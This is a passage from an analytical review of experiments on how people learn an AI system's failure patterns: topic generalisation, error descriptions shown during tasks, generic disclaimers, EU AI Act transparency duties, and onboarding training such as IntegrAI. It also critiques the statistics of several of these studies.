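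The black-box label also lowered people's expectations of the AI, which would by itself make them less willing to give it everything, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations. The evidence that the label led to better choices is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group was less likely to give everything to the AI, but no more likely to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the two types of problem by school level for the second sample.

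More than half of the participants made the best choice even with Morgan. The boundary was about as easy to learn as possible, because there were two types of problem, each marked by a coloured border, and participants had 60 rounds of practice. People can apparently overcome projection under those conditions, though over a third of the Morgan group still gave everything to the AI or made another inferior choice.

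Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes, which were all equally useless as answers but not equally understandable. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones. Only about 6 parents (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it.

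The kind of error can therefore change what people do, not only what they report in a survey. But the parents were deciding whether to use Dewey at all. A parent who gives up on it because of one bizarre answer loses a mostly accurate tool without learning which of its other answers to check.

### From one subject to another

Users generalise across subjects as well as levels of difficulty. For example, someone who has seen an AI answer geography questions also has to judge how well it will do at maths. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 203 crowd workers, who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores.

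The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Without feedback, workers expected the AI to score 3.0 points above themselves and the human 0.8 points above. Feedback corrected most of this, but after all 16 sets, workers who had the more accurate partners still rated the AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally good human.

To find out what workers believed about particular topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on

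ability − difficulty

Here both were the worker's beliefs about the partner, inferred from the worker's estimates. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted the workers' later estimates better than one with a single overall ability. People noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others.

Workers didn't separate the topics enough, though. They expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, although scores across topics were about equally correlated for AIs and people. After the first round with a less accurate AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After four sets on each topic, their estimates still clustered around the AI's overall average. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, which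 leads users to rely too little on the AI where it is strongest and too much where it is weakest.

The comparison with real systems is weakened because the researchers picked models separately for each topic to match the human scores, so the "AI" could be several models under one name. Workers may have been reasonable to expect a single system's abilities to be more even across topics, but their slowness to revise that expectation is harder to justify.

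*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered far more subjects with far less evidence on each. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, physics and moral reasoning.

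For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A single answer about a sitcom gives people little reason to change their mind about arithmetic. The workers who marked an AI down on every topic had more evidence, because they had seen one partner's scores on whole sets of questions. Dreyfuss and Raux add that people probably see some abilities, such as maths and physics, as more closely related than others.

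Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, it predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colour would have little effect on people's confidence in the AI on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change it.

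They then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight language models. Their score for each question was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the predicted belief that it would be right, and α sets how much wrong answers count. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight. When α was 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the lowest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes are costly, people may do worse with a more capable model because it gives them false confidence.

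A more capable AI can, in principle, lead its users to make more errors. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second is never worse on any question, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic calculus too, and end up with more errors than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

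The evidence that GPT-4 was worse in this way is weak. It scored 0.379 at α = 99, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best score, 0.392. At that weight, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so people would have put the chance that those answers were right at just over 60%, whichever model gave them. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only a point or two, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The more striking result is that people would have had misplaced confidence in all eight models.

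### Eighty videos with the same assistant

Most of these people had little experience with the AI they were judging. Longer use of one assistant on one task might teach them more. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in videos of vessels in mouse brains. A simulated assistant recommended an answer for each of 80 videos. For the first 40, players saw the correct answer after each decision.

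The assistant was right 75% of the time for everyone, so it made ten errors in each set of 40. For one group, it made five errors on stalled vessels and five on flowing ones. For a second group, nine of the ten errors were on stalled vessels, and for a third, nine were on flowing vessels.

Afterwards, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of error the assistant made. When they had to choose, 62% said that it made equal numbers of errors on both types. That figure includes the balanced group, for whom this was the right answer. In the two groups with lopsided errors, 21 of the 33 players who answered still chose "equal", and only 9 correctly named the type with more errors. (The survey data are missing for some of the first participants.)

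The rule was short but noisy. The assistant was wrong on 45% of the vessels of one type and 5% of the other, so there were errors on both sides of the boundary, as in the version that had given Marvin's players the most trouble. These players also had less reason to look for a rule, since they could judge each video for themselves.

Players improved from 66% to 73% correct with the assistant's help, but were still slightly less accurate than the assistant itself. Those whose assistant made most of its errors on flowing vessels accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations, while those whose assistant mostly missed stalls accepted about half. Inkpen and colleagues attribute this difference to the players' own skill. Working alone, players had recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so they were better able to notice when the assistant wrongly called a flowing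 vessel stalled.

The researchers deliberately told players nothing about the assistant's accuracy or the kinds of error it made. They suggest that developers who have reliable figures on these should show them to users, along with more detail about when and how the AI fails.

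## Describing where the system fails: notes on AI behaviour shown during a task

A developer who has measured where a system fails can tell users, so they don't have to learn this from the system's mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short notes that appeared beside a case whenever it belonged to a group the AI often got wrong. Two of their examples are "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" and "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time."

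Notes about a failure are useful when the failure can't easily be fixed. Cabrera and colleagues argue that repairing one failure can cause unrelated ones, and that the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find. In the meantime, users need some way of working with the imperfect system.

### Hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

The researchers recruited 225 US workers from Mechanical Turk and divided them among three tasks. Some judged whether a review of a Chicago hotel came from a real guest or from an online worker who had made it up. Others sorted satellite images into ten classes or identified birds from ten species. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers along with the notes. (The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.)

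Each participant labelled 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten cases came from two groups on which it did much worse.

| Task | AI right on 2 of 5 (40%) | AI right on 1 of 5 (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
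| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The AI was therefore right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%, although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

### Correcting the AI's failures

People who had both the AI and the notes scored significantly higher than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Some of that gain could have come from the AI's answers, so isolating the effect of the notes requires a comparison with participants who saw only those answers. That comparison showed no significant difference in overall accuracy in any of the tasks. The results don't support the claim by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbot errors, that the notes improved appropriate reliance across all three domains.

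The notes helped most clearly with woodpeckers. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they trusted its mistakes. Those who also saw the notes didn't have this problem. On the bird task as a whole, participants who saw the notes achieved complementary performance, beating people working alone by about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 16).

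The notes on wrens made no significant difference, but there was also less to gain from them. A participant who always chose the other bird in the pair would get three of the five wrens right instead of the AI's two. With the woodpeckers, she would get four right instead of one.

More surprisingly, the notes didn't significantly improve accuracy on either group of difficult hotel reviews, and participants who saw them still scored below the AI's 73% overall. They would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, by accepting the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversing it wherever a note appeared. This was a yes/no task, so if the AI is right on 20% of a group, the opposite answer is right on the other 80%.

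Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People working alone got only 56% of the reviews right, so the participants couldn't rely much on their own judgement. Some may also have been reluctant to call a review fake just because an unreliable AI had called it genuine. An explicit instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

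The satellite notes failed for a different reason. People got about 90% of the images right without help, so they could already see when the AI had mistaken a meadow for a golf course.

### Relying on the AI where it is stronger

Notes about weak spots could also make people more willing to accept the AI's other answers, because a user who knows that most errors fall in two groups has less reason to worry about the rest. Cabrera and colleagues consider this the more consistent of the two effects and say it contributed to the higher scores on reviews and birds.

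The evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Compared with people who had no AI, participants scored about 14 points higher on ordinary reviews with the AI alone and about 21 points higher with both the AI and the notes. The notes may account for the extra 7 points, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two groups that used the AI. On ordinary satellite images, the notes seem to have added about one point. The experiment doesn't refute the idea, because with roughly 23 people in each condition it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

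If the effect is real, it creates a risk outside the laboratory. Seven of the simulated AI's eight errors fell in groups that had notes, so participants could safely take the absence of a note as a good sign. A real developer knows only some of a system's failures, so users who relax whenever no note appears could miss undocumented errors.

Participants may also need practice before such notes help them. On the reviews, participants with the notes started at about the same accuracy as those with only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case. The researchers hadn't planned a hypothesis about learning, so this result needs replication. The notes didn't significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, even though they had read that it was usually wrong on some groups.

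### What a note must contain

A usable note has to identify a group of cases, give the AI's error rate for that group, and offer the user something better to do.

In the experiment, the computer matched each note to the right cases. A system in real use could easily do this for reviews under 50 words, but the image groups depended on what the picture really showed, which the system is there to work out. It could instead attach a note whenever its own answer was "cloud" or "glacier". The developer would then need to measure how often those answers are wrong, which may differ from how often the system misclassifies real clouds and glaciers. If users have to recognise the group themselves, the description must rely on things they can observe. A doctor could apply "patients under 40 with low blood pressure", but not "patients unlike those in the training data".

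The size of the AI's error rate matters because the user has to compare it with her own. Suppose the AI is right about 60% of a difficult group of patients. If mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, a doctor who would be right about 70% of those patients should use her own judgement, while one who would be right about 50% should still accept the AI's recommendation. A note such as "This system is often wrong about such patients" could lead both doctors to override it.

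Even users who know an AI's precise error rate may not know what to do instead when it is wrong. If an AI chooses among ten bird species and is wrong, nine possibilities remain. A note that names the two species it confuses leaves only one obvious alternative. In medicine, it might be better to order another test.

Cabrera and colleagues also recommend keeping notes simple and reserving them for common or serious failures, because people start to ignore alerts that appear constantly. Their participants saw ten notes in a session of about 15 minutes, which is little evidence of whether a doctor would still read such notes after six months.

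### Why overall accuracy cannot settle a single case

Developers more often publish one accuracy figure for the whole system. Suppose the readmission classifier is correct for 135 of 150 patients, or 90%, and the doctor on her own would be correct for 70% of any group of patients. If she knows only the classifier's overall accuracy, she should accept every recommendation.

But the classifier might be right about 133 of 140 ordinary patients and only 2 of 10 young patients with low blood pressure. If the doctor decided those ten cases herself, she would get about 7 right instead of 2. Another classifier could have the same overall accuracy with its errors spread evenly, getting 126 of the 140 and 9 of the 10 right. If the doctor overrode that classifier for the same ten patients, she would get about two fewer right.

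| Classifier with 90% accuracy | Correct if she accepts everything | Correct if she decides alone for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Errors concentrated in the ten | 135 of 150 | 140 of 150 |
| Errors spread evenly | 135 of 150 | 133 of 150 |

The overall figure is true of both classifiers, but the doctor should treat the ten patients differently in each case.

Knowing an AI's overall error rate can still help people decide how much to rely on it in general. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants who learned the AI's error rate made fewer mistakes in a classification task and followed its biased recommendations less often.

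The stated accuracy has to be right, though. In the experiment with the notes, it was 17 points too high. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this shouldn't affect their comparisons, because everyone who used the AI saw the same figure. But it may have led participants without notes to trust the AI too much on woodpeckers, which would make the notes look more useful than they would be with a correct figure.

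### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A general warning is even less specific than an accuracy figure. It appears in the same words with every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. It can help them tell right advice from wrong only if it prompts them to check and they can find the error. Experiments with chatbots have produced little evidence that this happens.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer as part of an experiment with 400 US participants. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice generated with GPT-4o and could revise their answers. The advice on the LSAT questions was designed to be wrong about half the time. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because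 the chatbot might not have complete information.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as "right" if it would have improved the participant's estimate, and as "accepted" if she moved at least 99% of the way to the AI's number.

| Task and condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% |
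| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Jars, no disclaimer | 47% | 32% |
| Jars, disclaimer | 39% | 21% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer seems to have reduced participants' acceptance of wrong advice without reducing their acceptance of right advice, and the ratio between the two improved significantly (p = 0.04). On the jar task, participants accepted less of both, and the ratio didn't improve significantly under any of the three definitions of acceptance the researchers tried.

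One possible reason is that participants can reread an argument to look for a flaw but can't count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues suggest instead that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt habitual reliance on the LSAT questions. Either way, the result is fragile because it depends on two questions and was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of this ratio across three aids. The share of correct final answers on the LSAT questions didn't change significantly.

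ChatGPT's warning that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 fourth-year students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

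Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. That is plausible, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include the warning either halving or doubling the odds of changing an answer. The researchers also wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so no recommendation was clearly wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether the warning changed students' acceptance of advice in general, and can't show whether it affected over-reliance.

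Stronger wording doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), researchers told some participants to remain sceptical and check every piece of advice. This improved their performance in only one of four experiments, and in two others performance tended to get slightly worse. A general warning worked better in the work on AI bias, where it reduced classification errors in the second experiment. In the third, however, the warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while they were using the AI, and helped only later, when they made decisions on their own.

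A warning can also make people more suspicious of AI without protecting them from a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) tested several interventions, including ChatGPT's disclaimer, with a misleading AI-written article about trickle-down economics. Blanchard and colleagues report that interventions aimed at AI as the source increased general scepticism towards AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the article's misinformation.

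In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot medical advice, participants trusted inaccurate advice less than accurate advice. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. The effects varied with the symptoms described. Participants' answers are at best indirect evidence of what people would do when ill.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed, and that targeted information looks more promising. The claim about targeted information is still tentative, because the experiment with notes on reviews, satellite images and birds did not compare those notes with a general warning.

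Blanchard and colleagues think that disclaimers give organisations only limited protection from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to supply more than a general warning. A provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 13*, providers must give deployers instructions for use that include:

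- the accuracy that deployers can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific people or groups on whom deployers will use it
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately.

The requirement to describe circumstances that affect accuracy comes closest to requiring a description of failure patterns. The requirement on groups concerns groups of people, so it would cover failures on young patients with low blood pressure but not on hotel reviews with too many exclamation marks.

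The instructions are for the deployer, so a hospital could receive them without its doctors reading them. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* covers the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, to disregard or override its output, and to remain aware of automation bias. The article describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

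Article 14 doesn't require a warning beside each difficult case. A provider might try to meet its provision on automation bias with a standing reminder, but the experiments on disclaimers give little reason to expect this to prevent many errors.

Neither article applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as its date of entry into force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty to provide instructions will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to EU safety legislation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the 2027 date covers sections 1 to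 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the duties on human oversight.

No experiment seems to have tested whether instructions of this kind help users catch a system's errors. The nearest evidence comes from single sentences shown beside the relevant cases, and even those had mixed results. A direct test could give some users the full instructions, others only the overall accuracy figure, and others short notes during the task, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong advice. Users with the full instructions would have the hardest job, because they would have to remember a failure pattern and recognise new cases that fit it. Researchers have tried to teach this skill in training sessions before people start work.

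## Teaching failure patterns before use: why it worked for images and not for a language model

Training requires users to remember more than a note shown beside each case does, but it also lets them practise and find out immediately when they have trusted the AI too much.

### Lessons that users write for themselves

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, gave people selected examples and let them work out the AI's failure pattern. The 150 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, answered questions about short Wikipedia passages or let a simulated AI answer instead. The passages covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

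One group of 50 participants first trained on nine questions, which an algorithm had picked by assuming that people judge a new case by similar ones they remember. After each question, participants saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two similar questions that showed where the topic ended, and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote down a lesson, ideally something like "the AI is bad at soccer".

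Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question. A lesson would be too broad, for example, if someone wrote that the AI was good at "people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

In the test that followed, the trained group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, and an untrained group scored 57.6. The comparison slightly disadvantages the trained group, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Trained participants who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8, against 53.5 for those who wrote inaccurate ones. Careful reading may explain part of that gap, since careful readers probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly.

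The errors had no noise and a single word could describe each topic, yet half the participants missed the pattern. The researchers therefore decided to write the lessons for them.

### Finding regions and putting them into words

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this with a program called IntegrAI. It looks for groups of cases, called regions, where people should change how they rely on the AI. People don't need a lesson about a region where the AI often fails if they already ignore the AI there.

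The program therefore needs data on what people do without training. For a task with road images, 25 people judged images alone and then with the AI, and the researchers recorded when they chose to use its answer. From these records on 400 images, they trained models to predict what people would do with the rest. The value of a region is then

gain = mistakes people make by habit − mistakes they would make by following the recommendation

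The recommendation is either "use the AI" or "ignore it". If people make 50 mistakes on a region of 200 images and would make 30 by always using the AI there, the gain is 20 fewer mistakes.

The program searches for such regions by first turning each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. A region is all the cases within some distance of a central point. The program adjusts the centre, the distance and the weight of each number to maximize the gain. It rejects regions that are very small or very large, and favours those in which one recommendation suits most of the cases. It then looks for the next region.

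Users can't interpret a list of numbers, so a language model describes the region in words. It first receives captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a summary. The program then finds two counterexamples: the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model receives these too and writes a new summary.

In one example, the region contained night-time highways without cars. The first summary included the highways and the night but not the empty road, because captions rarely describe what is absent. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the summaries described the highway as clear. Cases from outside the region also helped in a simpler test, where the language model described a set of apple pictures as "apple" when it was given such cases and as "fruit" when it was not.

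Users then take one lesson per region. They judge a case with the AI's help and learn whether they and the AI were right. Next they read the description of the region, the recommendation, and how accurate people and the AI are there. They can also browse other examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on two tasks, with about 50 people from the recruitment site Prolific in each group. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with the help of Faster R-CNN, an object-detection model. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which gave them answers and one-sentence explanations. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers used 14 subjects: five where GPT-3.5 did unusually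 well, five where it did unusually badly, and four in between.

Everyone who used the AI, trained or not, first read a card with its average accuracy and its accuracy on some subgroups. Some participants also saw the program's recommendations during the test.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
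| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Training and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice with feedback, no descriptions | 80.4% | (not tested) |

On the traffic light task, training raised participants' accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Trained participants had higher average accuracy than either people or the AI alone, but the researchers statistically tested only the difference between trained and untrained users of the AI.

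On the exam questions, training made no difference. Recommendations without training seem to have made things worse, but the 5-point drop could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.10).

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. The first is that GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, so someone who distrusted it on an exam question would often replace its answer with a worse one. This was less of a problem with traffic lights, which people could find about as well as the AI. The second reason is that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, so participants may already have known when to be careful.

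The first reason is plausible, but the evidence that the two tasks differ is weaker than it looks. Based on the published standard errors, the gain on traffic lights could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 points, and the effect on exam questions could be anywhere from a 5-point loss to a 4-point gain. The difference between the two effects is barely distinguishable from zero.

It is also unclear that the descriptions caused the gain on images. Here are shortened versions of three of the ten that the program produced:

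- city streets and highways in the daytime, in different weather, with pedestrians, cars, traffic lights and signs
- outdoor scenes by day or night, with several cars, traffic lights and traffic signs
- city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signage.

Almost any road image fits all three, so they can't have helped participants much in deciding when to trust the AI. The program also did badly at recovering known regions that the researchers had planted in the road images. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance gives about 0, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.17 on the exam questions.

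Practice is a more likely cause. Participants who practised with feedback but saw no descriptions reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this wasn't a significant improvement over no training, and take it as a sign that the regions mattered. But the full training beat practice alone by only 2.2 points, which is well within the range of chance. (The practice group also saw examples from a different region-finding program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the descriptions anyway.)

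### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked why the training had failed for GPT-3.5. The model's errors may have had no pattern, the program may have failed to find the pattern, or participants may have learned it but the improvement didn't show up in team accuracy.

To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two numbers:

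coverage = errors in the group / all the AI's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose an AI answers 200 school maths questions and gets 50 wrong. Of the 30 questions that involve converting units, it gets 12 wrong and 18 right. The coverage of "unit conversion" is 12/50, or 24%, and its error ratio is 12/18, or 0.67. The table compares this group with a broader and a narrower one.

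| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 36 | 84 | 72% | 0.43 | 30% |
| Unit conversion | 12 | 18 | 24% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Unit conversion with fractions | 3 | 1 | 6% | 3.00 | 75% |

A warning about word problems would cover most of the errors, but users who followed it would also reject 84 correct answers. A warning about unit conversion with fractions would usually be right but would cover few of the errors.

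Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. At that ratio, the AI fails on a third of the group, not half. They note that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that in medicine even a ratio of 0.33 (one answer in four wrong) might deserve a warning.

Some patterns met this standard. For GPT-3.5, they included all five subjects in the mathematics part of MMLU and two subjects in the health part, where those two accounted for 36.7% of the errors. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled by the skill they require, five weak skills accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors.

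GPT-4o, the more capable model, had only one failure pattern, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Even a user who learned that pattern perfectly would get no warning of nearly nine errors in ten. The skill labels may not capture every pattern, but this is a discouraging sign for teaching failure patterns if better models tend to make more scattered mistakes.

### Whether a program can find them

Stringham and colleagues knew the AI's weak subjects and skills, so they could test whether four automatic methods would rediscover them. In the simplest, they gave GPT-4o the questions the AI had got wrong and asked what those questions had in common. In another, they also included questions the AI had got right, for contrast. The other two methods, including IntegrAI, first grouped the questions by their embeddings and then used a language model to describe each group.

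A second language model, o3-mini, rated how closely the generated descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The researchers averaged the highest ratings for each pattern across all patterns. They consider a description rated 4 detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important.

| AI and questions | Simple prompt | IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|
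| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 4.47 | 2.40 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 3.66 | 3.05 |

The simple prompt did better in five of the seven cases. For abstract algebra, for instance, its description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, while IntegrAI's was about "complex mathematical problem-solving". But even the simple prompt reached 4 only once. Adding the AI's written reasoning to the prompt helped in some cases and hurt in others.

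Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why the training failed on the exam questions. That explanation doesn't fit very well with what the 2023 participants were taught. For that experiment, IntegrAI had access to the subject labels, and most of its descriptions simply named a subject, such as sociology, marketing, or logical fallacies. They were much clearer than the descriptions of road images, where the training worked.

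### Twenty people and twenty questions

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the training on exam questions with a different measure of success. Their 20 participants said, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They learned the 2023 descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, then went through the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009). The effect was large by the usual convention, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d). People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained an average of 20 percentage points, and those with one gained 11.

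The gains varied a great deal between subjects, and in four of them participants got worse.

| Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Stringham and colleagues think that participants matched questions to the wrong description. None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but one described the AI as doing well on sociology, and a question about right and wrong can look like sociology. Participants expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before training, and on only three afterwards. They also seem to have matched machine learning and statistics questions to "mathematical and quantitative questions", where they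 had learned that the AI was weak.

So a description can be accurate and still mislead people about cases just outside it. The counterexamples in IntegrAI are supposed to prevent this, but they have little to correct when "sociology" already describes sociology questions well. Users would also need to be told which similar-looking questions the lesson doesn't cover.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) reports much less trouble with applying a rule. Participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time. Participants found it harder to arrive at the right model. The two results are compatible if the difficulty lies in vague categories. A person who knows an algorithm's exact objective can work out what it will do next, but a category like "related to sociology" leaves her to decide what counts.

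### How much of the improvement is real

The experiment had no control group that repeated the questions without training, so it can't show how much repetition contributed to the gain. Participants may have answered differently the second time because they had thought about the questions more or better understood what the researchers wanted. They got no feedback on the first round, though, so repetition alone probably wouldn't produce such a large gain.

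The participants were also unusual, because they were doctoral students in the researchers' own field and those students' friends. The researchers had first tried Prolific, but in a pilot with six people, many answers were nonsensical or ignored the instructions. Even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. The students and their friends understood the task, but people who know the researchers may try harder to apply what they have just learned.

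The scoring is a bigger concern. Five of each participant's 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to these was apparently "uncertain". Nobody could have known that before the training, and the score on these questions rose from 0.00 to 0.63 afterwards. This change alone would add about 16 points to the overall score (0.63 × 5/20), which is most of the average gain and might be nearly all of it. Participants had learned to recognise that no lesson applied, which is useful but different from predicting when GPT-3.5 will be wrong.

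A caption in the appendix also describes the correct options as those "based on the onboarding". If the researchers scored all answers that way, the result shows that participants learned the guidelines, but not how well the guidelines predicted GPT-3.5's errors on these questions.

### Predicting errors or making better decisions

Stringham and colleagues propose their measure because team accuracy can hide what people have learned. Suppose GPT-3.5 is right on 40% of one group of 20 questions and 85% of another 80. A user who has learned this pattern perfectly, but would get only 35% of the first group right on her own, still does better by accepting the model's answers there, so her learning may not show up in team accuracy.

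| What she does with the 20 weak questions | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answers | 76 |
| Answers them herself | 75 |
| Asks an expert who is right 90% of the time | 86 |

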